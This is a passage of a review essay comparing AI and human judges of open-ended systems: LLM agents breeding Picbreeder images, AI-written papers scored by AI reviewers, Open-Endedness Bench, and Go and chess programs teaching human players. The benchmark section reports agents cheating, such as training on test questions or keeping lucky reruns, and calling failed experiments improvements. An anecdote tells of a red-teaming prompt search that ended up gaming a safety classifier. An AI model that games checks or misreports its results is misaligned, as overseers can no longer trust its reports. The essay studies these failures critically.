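| 50% random selections | 0.085 | 0.633 | 0.709 | 0.260 |
| 75% random selections | 0.084 | 0.639 | 0.706 | 0.303 |
| 100% random selections | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
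| No previous turns | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| 2 previous turns | 0.083 | 0.583 | 0.675 | 0.339 |
| 10 previous turns | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Whole session, plus a request for novelty | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

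The default agents scored 0.614 on visual coverage and random selection scored 0.612, a difference well within the noise. Semantic coverage was also nearly the same. The agents' recall was clearly better than chance, roughly three quarters of the way from the random archive's score to the human archive's. So Gemini's choices made the pictures look more like recognizable things, as the prompt requested, but the collection was no more spread out than the random archive.

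The random archive also reaches 90% of the human archive's radius, although it looks mostly like blobs. Visual coverage evidently depends a lot on differences that people would not care about. The six runs give some idea of how much the agents' scores vary by luck, but there was only one Picbreeder, so nobody knows what a second crowd of visitors would have scored.

A high tree balance is not obviously good, since the random archive has the highest. The default agents scored 0.235, well below the humans' 0.363, because they kept branching from the same few pictures.

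### Noise, memory and personalities

In the noise experiments, a random action replaced the agent's decision in a set share of selection steps. At 25% noise, visual coverage rose to 0.638 and semantic coverage to 0.717. Recall fell only at higher noise levels. The researchers also judged by eye that the noisier archives were less sharp and refined. Even when every selection within a session was random, the agents still chose which picture to branch from, and the trees remained far less balanced than the random baseline's. Earle and colleagues call this "stubborn favoritism" and think it could be a barrier to using such models to drive open-ended search.

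Agents with no memory of previous turns published duplicates, and coverage collapsed. Remembering one previous turn fixed much of that, but two were worse than one, and ten were worse still. In the ten-turn runs, the archives filled with near-photographic images of soda-can lids seen from above. The project page, also called *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, has a leaderboard from one of these runs on which every slot is a can lid with an average rating of 5.00 out of 5. The researchers suspect that a longer history reinforces whatever the agent had already settled on.

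The archive sample probably helps favourites survive between sessions. Three of its five sets (top-rated, best recent and most branched) depend on what earlier instances of the same model liked, so a popular image, such as a can lid, will keep turning up as a starting point. The original human site displayed similar categories, but to people with different tastes. Secretan and colleagues found that most of the top-rated images there did not come from top-rated parents.

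The results for agents that could see the whole session are harder to interpret, because their prompt also included instructions not to publish anything redundant or boring and to explain how their picture differed from the most similar one in the archive. Earle and colleagues write that diversity peaks in this setting, but in the table only semantic coverage does, by 0.001.

For the third experiment, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,000 one-line personality traits, such as acting like a skeptical critic who finds everything derivative, or preferring images that evoke the smell of campfire smoke. Each session began with one trait drawn from a pool of 10, 100 or 1,000. With 10 traits, coverage did not improve, apparently because agents with the same trait kept to the same part of the archive. One agent, seeking "the dry red color of terracotta clay", produced a large set of nearly identical red swatches.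 With 1,000 traits, an agent seldom found earlier images made under its own trait in the archive sample, so it had to build on images it would not otherwise have chosen. Visual coverage rose to 0.665, about three quarters of the way from the random score to the human score, and semantic coverage reached 0.734, slightly above the human 0.730.

By these measures the agents came close to matching people. But between 10% and 20% of the pictures in the 1,000-personality archives were dense, mostly grey, psychedelic patterns that the researchers could not interpret. Such patterns were almost absent from the other settings. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial attacks, inputs that exploit a model's errors. An agent looking for the visual equivalent of a wailing siren might accept a buzzing texture, and a later agent looking for jealousy might accept the same one. The researchers suggest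 that such pictures could become "hubs" that satisfy many preferences at once. If Gemini captions each one differently, semantic coverage rises even if the pictures would all look alike to a person.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had met this problem with the same kind of picture in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). When they evolved images to score highly with an image classifier, the network confidently labelled pictures that people could not recognise. Their counterexample was Picbreeder, where people had bred pictures that both people and networks could often recognise. The encoding can produce both kinds of picture, so it matters a great deal which observer selects.

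Earle and colleagues propose captioning the same picture many times and measuring how much the captions vary. If a grey texture gets a new description each time, its apparent novelty comes from the captioner. They leave this test for future work, so nobody knows how much of the 0.734 would remain after correcting for this variation.

### Two routes to a car

The human archive and one of the agents' archives both contain a car, and the two cars look rather alike. Earle and colleagues traced the published ancestors of each. The human line has six published pictures and runs from a face to an eye to a frog to a car. The agents' line has nine, and the project page gives their titles: Chrome Bird, Driver's Seat, Dashboard View, Vintage Chrome, Chrome Insignia, Vintage Hood Ornament, Chrome Roadster, Chrome Speedster and Chrome Streamliner.

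After the bird, every step in the agents' line is a car part, a car or a piece of chrome, and the last three are variations on one car. The archive sample doesn't include titles, so each new instance must have picked up the theme from the picture in front of it. The human line is closer to Stanley's story about the alien, where the step before the car looks nothing like a car. Earle and colleagues conclude that people change the meaning more than the agents do from one published image to the next.

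The researchers picked this single pair of lineages because the endpoints matched, and the lineages include only published pictures. A person could breed for several hundred generations before publishing, but an agent had to publish after 20. Some of the larger human steps may therefore span many generations of unpublished pictures.

The agents' search did leave some structure inside the networks. The researchers took one skull that agents had bred and varied its network's weights one at a time. The skull changed smoothly and mostly went on looking like a skull, but no weight had as clear a meaning as in a skull that people had bred, where single weights control things like opening the mouth or winking an eye. In a skull that gradient descent had fitted directly, similar changes wreck the picture. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the agents' skull was cruder to begin with and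 the gradient-descent network had a different, fixed structure.

### A model grades what people chose

Earle and colleagues started from the impression that the human archive is "instinctively" more evocative and diverse than anything the agents produced, then built measures to capture it. They did not ask anyone outside the team to rate the archives, but they recommend doing so.

Three of the four measures depend on models. SigLIP 2 measures how far apart the pictures are and how closely they resemble nouns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also bred and rated the pictures, writes the captions for both the human archive and its own. An embedding can miss differences that people notice, as CLIP's did in ASAL, and models predict people's interest much less accurately for unfamiliar items. These measures may also miss some of the reasons people on Picbreeder chose pictures. One of the site's ten most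 common tags was "Cool Pattern", but a cool pattern adds to recall only if it resembles one of the 1,824 nouns more closely than any other picture does.

This matters most for the 1,000-personality archives. Judged by semantic coverage, the agents matched the people, but in the researchers' view up to a fifth of the archive is rubbish that the measure counted as variety. The researchers' reading seems more likely, given how the captions could inflate the score, but it rests on the judgement of six people who already preferred the human archive. A blind comparison by outside raters would be better evidence than either.

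The study can only show how archives of 2,000 pictures differ when a model makes the selections under various conditions. Its measures, like ASAL's score, do not test novelty or learnability as the 2024 definition uses those terms.

### Why the agents did worse

Most of the candidate explanations concern what people have that the agents lack.

The memory experiment varied only what an agent could see of its current session. Each session began with a new instance that had no memory of earlier ones, whereas a regular visitor to Picbreeder might remember months of breeding. The results suggest that the agents do not need a longer transcript of the current session. The experiment did not test whether a lasting memory of the site would help, and Earle and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models on past sessions to find out.

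Variety among users has the best support, since adding personalities raised coverage and balance more consistently than anything else. On the original site, *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) notes, many users with different strategies and motivations often contributed to the same long lineage, and Secretan and colleagues show a single family tree that 30 people built. But the users were less varied than their number suggests. By 2010, one user had published over 2,500 of the roughly 7,500 images, and the ten most productive users, about 2% of those registered, had published over half of the top-rated ones. A thousand different tastes may therefore not be necessary. A one-line prompt is also a poor substitute for a different person, since all 1,000 personalities shared the same weights.

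Another suggestion is that people are bolder, or more willing to act on a whim. The noise experiment comes closest to testing this, but acting on a whim is different from acting at random. Stanley picked the picture with the sinking eyes because he noticed that it had begun to look like a car. Similarly, Sakana AI says people seem better at recognising a lucky accident, refining it and then making a larger leap, while the agents notice interesting patterns and get stuck in them. Random selections give an agent more accidents, and in moderation they did increase variety, but they don't make it better at telling which accidents are worth pursuing. None of the interventions tried to improve that ability.

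The models' training may also be responsible. Earle and colleagues speculate that developers have tuned these models to be as helpful as possible on tasks with checkable answers, which could make them less likely to explore. They did not compare tuned models with untuned ones, which would have tested this directly. They did compare several models, but these differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushroom shapes. The smaller Gemini models drifted towards fine-grained noise, and two open Qwen models ended up producing little else. Mixing several Gemini models in one archive also gave lower recall than using 2.5 Pro alone.

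The goal in the prompt would be the easiest explanation to test. An agent that has to produce familiar objects has good reason to keep a car seat, turn it into a dashboard and carry on to a car, but little reason to follow a strange face when it is unclear where it leads. The researchers estimate that a run with full session memory and about 10,000 images costs around $10,000, or roughly $2,000 for a run of 2,000 sessions. For about $2,000 per run, they could delete the sentence that sets the goal and see whether the lineages change.

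## AI-written research papers judged by AI reviewers and by people

Hughes and colleagues illustrated their definition with a human research lab that produces papers and a human student who reads them. Language models can now do both jobs. Since 2024 they have written machine-learning papers from idea to bibliography, and other models have reviewed those papers. Research is a better place than Picbreeder to compare an AI observer's judgments with people's, because conferences keep records of thousands of human verdicts.

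### From an idea to a paper

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) describes the first of these systems, which Sakana AI developed with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia (UBC). People give it a small working program, such as one that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare, and one or two sample ideas. A language model then proposes a new idea with an experimental plan and scores the idea for interest, novelty and feasibility. The idea joins an archive, which the model reads before it proposes the next one. The model also searches Semantic Scholar, an online index of scientific papers, and discards the idea if it finds a close match. A coding assistant edits the program to test each surviving idea, runs up to five experiments, and turns its notes into a conference paper. Each paper costs about $10 to $15.

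An automated reviewer running on OpenAI's GPT-4o then reads the text, with the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, in its prompt. It scores soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall mark, lists strengths and weaknesses, and recommends acceptance or rejection. It writes five such reviews and then, prompted to act as the conference's area chair, combines them.

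In the design, these scores return to the archive so that later ideas can build on papers that did well. Lu and colleagues skipped this step in their experiments. They generated all the ideas first, about 50 per run, to test them in parallel, and noticed no drop in the average review score. Each idea could therefore build on earlier ideas but not on earlier results, and the run ended once the listed ideas were used up. UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) quotes Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, who still describes the open-ended version as a future possibility. He says that with more research, communities of AI agents could build on their own discoveries without end.

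*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs only a broad theme, with no starting program. OpenAI's o3 writes the proposals, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, and the system tries many variants of each experiment in parallel. GPT-4o chooses which variants to develop further, based on their results, training curves and plots. Under the 2024 definition, GPT-4o is a proxy observer, and it steers each project before the reviewer reads anything.

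### The automated reviewer against human committees

ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances, so researchers can check how often a model reaches the same decision as the conference. Lu and colleagues did this with 500 papers from 2022. Yamada and colleagues used a newer reviewer, running on OpenAI's o4-mini, and tested it separately on papers from 2025, whose outcomes the model could not have learned in training. For a human baseline, both teams used a 2021 NeurIPS experiment that sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees.

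Both teams emphasise *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Guessing gives 50%.

| Reviewer | Papers | Share accepted, of papers the conference accepted | Share accepted, of papers the conference rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second human committee | NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 17% | 66% |
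| GPT-4o | ICLR 2022 | 61% | 31% | 65% |
| o4-mini | ICLR 2017–2024 | 83% | 45% | 69% |
| o4-mini | ICLR 2025 | 83% | 52% | 66% |

The models match the human committee in balanced accuracy but make the opposite mistakes. On the 2025 papers, o4-mini accepted 52% of those that should have been rejected and rejected 17% of those that should have been accepted. The human committee's rates were the reverse. This difference matters for a system that produces mostly weak papers. If 10 papers in a batch of 100 deserved acceptance, at these rates o4-mini would accept about 8 of them along with 47 others, and the human committee would accept about 5 along with 15 others. An archive of the papers o4-mini accepted would consist mostly of papers that should have been rejected.

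Other models were worse reviewers. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted 95% of the papers ICLR had rejected, until Lu and colleagues raised its pass mark to 8.

Yamada and colleagues also report that their reviewer had a higher F1 score than the human committee, 0.62 to 0.49. F1 combines the share of good papers a reviewer accepts with the share of its accepted papers that are good, and it tends to rise when more of the papers in the sample are good. Random decisions scored 0.47 on the same ICLR papers, almost as high as the committee, so we can learn very little from this comparison.

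The 2024 comparison of scores needs a similar correction. Lu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 between the model's score for a paper and the average human score, but only 0.14 between two individual human reviewers. They conclude that the model agrees with the average reviewer better than reviewers agree with each other. However, an average is easier to predict than a single opinion, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If any two reviewers correlate at $r$, and reviewers are interchangeable, one more reviewer should correlate with the average of $k$ others at

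$$\rho_k=\frac{r}{\sqrt{r+(1-r)/k}}$$

With $r=0.14$, this gives 0.21 for an average of three reviewers and 0.23 for four, so the model's 0.18 is slightly worse than an extra human reviewer would have achieved.

The comparisons have other weaknesses. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the human and model figures come from different conferences. In the 2024 test, the accepted papers were polished final versions and the rejected ones were original submissions, which may have helped the model tell them apart. Human decisions may also become a less independent standard for comparison, because people who have read a model's opinion may be influenced by it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) covers a pilot of AI reviews at AAAI-26, another AI conference.

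All of these figures concern overall scores and final decisions, which depend on soundness, clarity and other qualities as well as novelty. A model could match people's scores and decisions by spotting sloppy experiments and unclear writing, without agreeing with them about what is new.

### How far the scores measure novelty or learnability

In the 2024 definition, novelty depends on what the observer has already seen from the same system. The automated reviewer reads one paper at a time and has no memory of the others, so it would presumably give about the same marks to a paper submitted twice. In a somewhat similar case from 2024, two of the ten papers that Lu and colleagues highlight split a diffusion model, a type of generative model, into two cooperating branches, and both scored 5. The equal scores may be fair, since Lu and colleagues thought the second paper was a very different take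 on a similar idea, but the reviewer could not compare the two.

The earlier check compares each idea with existing work, but it rejected few of them. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 generated the ideas, 146 of 154 passed its own novelty check. Yet Lu and colleagues report that separate runs, and even different models, often produced very similar ideas. An idea can be missing from Semantic Scholar and still be one that most models would suggest first.

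The reviewer does not measure learnability. Learnability could be tested by giving an observer the first ten papers from a run, asking it to predict the twentieth paper's results, and asking again after fifteen papers. At 15 dollars a paper, this would be affordable. The 2024 runs would probably have done badly, because no paper drew on another's findings, so the observer could have learned little beyond the system's habits.

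Human reviewers also judge papers one at a time, and conferences don't ask them to predict future work. But reviewers remember what they read, so this year's papers affect what will surprise them next year. The automated reviewer's weights don't change as it reads papers.

In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) propose something closer to the definition for research on human cognition. A critic model would score each discovery partly on its novelty relative to the system's earlier discoveries and partly on how simple its best explanation is. The scores would guide the next experiments. Jagadish and colleagues warn that such a critic could reward "theatrical novelty", and that a system could learn to produce superficially strange results to score well. They suggest combining several measures and testing the best discoveries on human participants.

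This kind of failure has already happened elsewhere. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, includes a case from Mikayel Samvelyan's team. The team searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, and used a classifier's score to decide which prompts to keep. The archive filled with prompts that made the classifier mislabel safe answers as unsafe. Comparing prompts with each other was more robust than scoring them. The AI Scientist has not yet had this problem with its reviewer, perhaps only because the reviewer's scores never influenced the next batch of ideas.

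### What people made of the papers

Lu and colleagues closely examined one of the papers, which was about diffusion models, a subject they had published on themselves. The system had given its own idea 9 for interest and 8 for novelty, but the automated reviewer gave the finished paper 5 and rejected it. The researchers thought the direction was interesting and well motivated. But they found a coding error that made one component do much less than the paper claimed, and they doubted the paper's explanation of why its method worked. In their view, seeing these problems took some knowledge of the field, and the automated reviewer caught them only in part. It also complained that the datasets were too simple, but the researchers had imposed that restriction. The paper also described a result that had got worse, from 0.090 to 0.093, as a "3.3% improvement".

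To get outside reviews, Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers by the successor system to an ICLR 2025 workshop on failures in deep learning. The organisers had agreed to this, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were written by an AI system but not which ones. One of the three papers, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. The organisers said it would very likely have been accepted, but the team withdrew it, as planned. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance.

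This was a real achievement, since nobody had edited the papers and the review was blind, but the bar was low. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three average papers would have been accepted. People had also picked the three from a larger batch, after checking that each suited the topic, had working code that matched its idea, and was correctly formatted. The team's own reviewers agreed that one paper was good enough for a workshop, but thought none was good enough for the main conference.

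Yamada and colleagues also report that papers have improved steadily with newer models, but their evidence is the automated reviewer's scores. On average, papers from recent models score close to the borderline for a workshop. The workshop's human reviewers judged only three papers, too few to show whether people would see the same improvement.

### Open-Endedness Bench: checking claims against logs

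A reviewer can spot an error such as the mislabelled "improvement" by reading the paper, but can't find a mismatch between a paper and its code without the code. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the agent's log, which records every message, command and result. The benchmark measures how well an agent handles evidence while working on open-ended tasks, such as improving a chip design when nobody knows the best one. Its name refers to these tasks, and it does not measure open-endedness in the sense of Hughes and colleagues.

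Shi and colleagues use language models as judges but keep their role narrow. GLM-5.3 (or Grok-4.6, for one of the three sets of logs) extracts the agent's claims and actions from the log, each with an exact quotation. A program discards any item whose quotation does not appear in the log. The model also answers closed questions, such as whether two statements mean the same thing. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer counts. Almost all the rest is counting. For instance, an experiment counts in the agent's favour if the agent read the result and reached a verdict that it did not later withdraw. In one run, 30 of 62 experiments met this standard, and 33 of 59 checks changed the status of something the agent had claimed. The run's score for experiments was the average of the two shares, 0.52. Three other scores cover evidence, revision of failed ideas, and cheating.

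Shi and colleagues could check only the cheating score against outside judgments. For 90 of the 119 runs, human auditors or other checkers working for the original benchmark had already ruled on whether the agent cheated. The new score flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which they had found cheating, and about a dozen in which they had not. The auditors looked only for training on test questions and using a forbidden model, whereas the new score also covers other kinds of cheating, such as rerunning a recipe and keeping the luckiest result. Some of the extra flags may therefore be correct, but the auditors' rulings don't show how many.

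All the scores were fairly stable. When the same model scored a run again, the median change was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and when a different model scored it, the median change was 0.08. This is evidence only of consistency, since two models can make the same mistake.

The logs show that these agents were poor observers of their own work. When they tried to speed up the training of a small language model, only 16% of the experiments they called improvements had beaten the run's best result so far. On the chip-design tasks, 29% had, compared with 31% of the experiments on which the agents gave no verdict, so on those tasks calling something an improvement carried no information. On the training task, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on an improvement that wasn't real. This is worrying for any system that is supposed to build on its own discoveries, because the errors would accumulate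 in its archive.

The benchmark measures novelty in one place, where the judge model decides whether a new idea differs substantially from what the run has already settled. This is closer to the 2024 definition than anything in The AI Scientist's reviewer, because it takes the run's own history into account. But Shi and colleagues treat the result as a description of an agent's style, with neither more nor less novelty counted as better, and they do not compare the model's judgements of novelty with people's.

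### Whether people learned anything

Grokking is a phenomenon in which a neural network's accuracy on unseen examples jumps long after it has mastered its training examples. One of the 2024 papers, *Grokking Through Compression*, proposed a link between this jump and the length of the shortest description of the network. It estimated that length crudely, by counting parameters above a threshold, and it included a made-up plot. The automated reviewer gave it a score of 3. Lu and colleagues thought the idea was particularly interesting but not well executed.

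Months later, DeMoss and colleagues published *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, which Dharna and colleagues describe as effectively the same idea, explored in more depth and with better execution. Clune suggested that people and AI had reached it separately by drawing on the same literature. (He and Cong Lu worked on both *The AI Scientist* and *AI Finds A Way*, so they are not neutral witnesses.)

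This match is some evidence that the system can propose ideas that interest people, since a human team thought a similar idea was worth a full paper, but it is only one match among hundreds of generated papers. It is very weak evidence that people can learn from AI-written papers, because the human researchers came up with the idea independently. If anything, that counts slightly against the paper's novelty, since an idea that people reach unaided can't be far beyond what they could have predicted. The automated reviewer's score of 3 may have been fair for the execution, but a system that kept only high-scoring papers would have discarded the idea.

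Dharna and colleagues also recount a case in which people did learn from a machine. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that combined simulated optical components, initially at random, to search for complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. The program saved useful arrangements to reuse in later designs. Krenn gave it two crystals, each able to produce pairs of photons with three possible shared colours, and expected the combined entanglement to have at most $3\times3=9$ dimensions. After a week the program had found a design that produced ten.

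Krenn worked out why after a few days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger. In the program's design, all the photons came from either the first crystal or the second, in a quantum superposition of the two, which added a possibility he had not counted. The program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn didn't know and that nobody had connected with this kind of entanglement. His team extended the idea to many other cases by hand. They later noticed that their counts of possible arrangements (1, 1, 6 and 6,240) matched a known sequence in graph theory, which led to further predictions. Several groups have since observed some of these in experiments.

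This is much stronger evidence than the grokking paper. The design surprised an expert, who could understand it after some study, and understanding it helped people make further discoveries. But the program was not a language model, and nothing in it judged what was interesting. It reported any design whose final quantum state met an exact condition, and this one stood out because Krenn had expected a limit of nine.

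## Superhuman Go and chess programs judged by human players

Krenn's program surprised one physicist with one design. Go and chess offer a larger test because thousands of skilled players have studied programs that beat them, and researchers can use wins and losses to measure whether those players improved.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround territory. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play it. A later version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, who said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*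 reports that this version lost 89–11 a few months later to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only from the rules and games against itself. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating at 5,185 and notes that no human has exceeded 3,900. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 should win about one game in 1,600 against it.

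### Four observers of one training run

Hughes and colleagues use AlphaGo as their first example of an open-ended system. Its artifacts are the successive *policies* it produces during training, where a policy is a rule for choosing a move in any position.

Hughes and colleagues argue that AlphaGo's policies are both novel and learnable for a strong human player. They are novel because they win with moves that professionals would rarely choose. They are learnable because people who study them get better, and further training still produces policies that beat those people. Hughes and colleagues cite *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that people can raise their win rate against AlphaGo. But that study measured the quality of moves in games between people and contains no win rates against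 AlphaGo.

A program that learns from scratch plays almost at random at first and then like a beginner, so an average player can follow its progress for a while. Once the program is far above that player's level, the player may find two policies equally baffling, even if one beats the other 89–11. More examples then stop improving the player's predictions, so the program no longer meets the learnability condition for that player.

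Hughes and colleagues say that a system stays open-ended only while it can educate its observers. A program can keep getting stronger after people can no longer learn from it, but the definition no longer counts it as open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues also see a safety problem, since people can't oversee a system if they can't grasp the significance of what it produces.

**An oracle that knows perfect play.** A perfect player could still fail to predict the blunders of an early policy. But if training moves the program towards perfect play, the oracle's predictions fit each later policy better, so novelty fails. (This assumes that the oracle doesn't mind which of several equally good moves the program picks.)

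A program can be treated as its own observer. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trains a neural network on its own games to predict which move its search will choose and who will win. Its training loss is therefore close to the observer's loss in the definition of open-endedness, and it falls as the program learns. However, KataGo learns only from positions in its own games.

The answers also depend on what the observer tries to predict. Once the program wins every game, an observer who predicts only the winner has nothing left to learn, but one who predicts moves can stay surprised for much longer.

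### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Shin and colleagues analysed 5.86 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, they had KataGo choose the best move and estimate the win rate after that move and after the player's move. Their quality score is 100 minus the difference. If KataGo estimates a 55% win rate for its move and 52% for the player's, the player's move scores 97.

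For 66 years the scores stayed comparatively flat. After AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017, they rose sharply.

The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the data. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that first departs from earlier games at move 10 scores 50. The score normally falls over the years because the data keep growing and games take longer to reach a new sequence. It jumped after superhuman programs arrived, which means players were departing from known sequences earlier.

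They then estimated how the quality of these first new moves and of all the others changed, controlling for the player and the move number. The table restates their estimates in percentage points of win rate, relative to the other moves played before AI.

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a player who improved by 0.60 points per move would finish the opening roughly 18 points ahead of an opponent who hadn't improved, by KataGo's estimate.

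The paper's title credits novelty with the improvement, but the table gives little support for this. New moves improved more than other moves, but they were mainly catching up and remained very slightly worse. Each game also has only one first new move, so the extra improvement of about half a point on that move adds less than 0.01 to the average over 60 moves. Playing a new move early might still help by leading to positions that the player handles better, which this comparison would miss. Shin and colleagues leave to future research whether AI caused the novelty and whether the novelty caused the better play.

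The researchers ran further tests of whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, and the quality of the remaining 60% rose as well. By move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any game in the record, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved. Players' replies also improved when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, dated just before superhuman AI arrived, so that a player who copied a program's new idea would get less credit for novelty. The trend hardly changed. These tests don't rule out that players memorised general patterns and applied them in new positions, but that is close to what people mean by learning.

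KataGo is the judge, so a player who adopts its style will tend to score well. This is less of a concern than Gemini grading its own pictures, because KataGo's estimates come from training on games that ended in a win or a loss.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, also compared professionals' moves before and after the arrival of an AI-powered Go program. According to *Computers and chess masters*, a review, they found little change until a free program appeared in early 2017. Move quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained much more. The review also describes a natural experiment in South Korea, where Go players serving in the army had no access to such programs and did not improve significantly, while players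 with access did. This is the best evidence that the programs caused the improvement, since both groups could have read about AlphaGo's famous games.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked at style instead of quality. They treated each position as a network of stone groups and contested areas. Two parts of the network have a strong link if random extra stones tend to change KataGo's forecast of who will control each. Their measure of *tension*, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, is high when many parts of the board depend on each other and a player can't settle one fight in isolation.

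Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed above its old level. In recent professional games it is close to, but doesn't match, the tension in games by Leela Zero, another superhuman program. The researchers take this as a sign that people learned from machines. They note that tension falls as amateurs get stronger, so general improvement in play can't explain the rise.

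The data still don't fully support their title. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo, when programs could not yet beat top professionals, and each four-year period contains only about 150 games. High tension also doesn't indicate skill, because random play and beginners' games produce even more of it. In balanced positions, professionals' error rates climb through the late middlegame, while those of the tournament programs seem to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that people have learned to enter more complex positions but still handle them less well than programs do.

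### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Most of this learning was informal. Players asked a program about a position and worked out the lesson for themselves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that people did not already have and teach them to top chess players. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the method in these steps:

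1. **Find promising positions.** The researchers took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points and kept positions from its games where they disagreed on the best move. The ideas involved were therefore likely to be ones that AlphaZero had acquired late in training.

2. **Extract a concept.** A concept here is a vector $v$ in the space of the network's internal activations. AlphaZero's search yields a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. The method looks for a vector with few non-zero entries that scores the preferred line at least as highly at every step:

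$$\min_v \|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every step } t$$

   Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step $t$ of the preferred and inferior lines. (As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy this, so the actual procedure must also demand some margin.)

3. **Check that it is teachable.** The researchers looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on others. In the examples they show, students learned much faster from these positions than from random ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

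4. **Check that it is new.** They tested whether the concept was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's activations on its own games than from its activations on human games. This removed 27.1% of what was left.

5. **Teach people.** Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, tried to solve puzzles built on the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

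Out of 1,000 candidate concepts, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The paper ties the first filter's 97.6% rejection rate to the choice of student, so the filter apparently discarded concepts that earlier versions already understood as well as ones they couldn't be taught.

Every observer before the last step was a machine. A concept counted as teachable if a weaker AlphaZero could learn it, and as new if AlphaZero's representation of human games did not capture it well. Only the grandmasters' results are direct evidence about people.

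| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but nearly half of the total gain came from the first, and the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with eight concepts up, two down and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.32. The gain might still be statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.02 at best, but it is much less certain than the paper suggests.

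The human part of the study also had no control group. The study compared how machine students learned from concept positions and from random positions, which showed that the concepts mattered. The grandmasters did not study random AlphaZero puzzles, so they may have learned only to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, though they think players at this level are less prone to it. They call the study a proof of concept, which is fair.

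In one puzzle the grandmasters learned from, White has to develop a bishop, and the grandmaster put it on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move exposes Black's king, so a few moves later White can get a better position by giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move.

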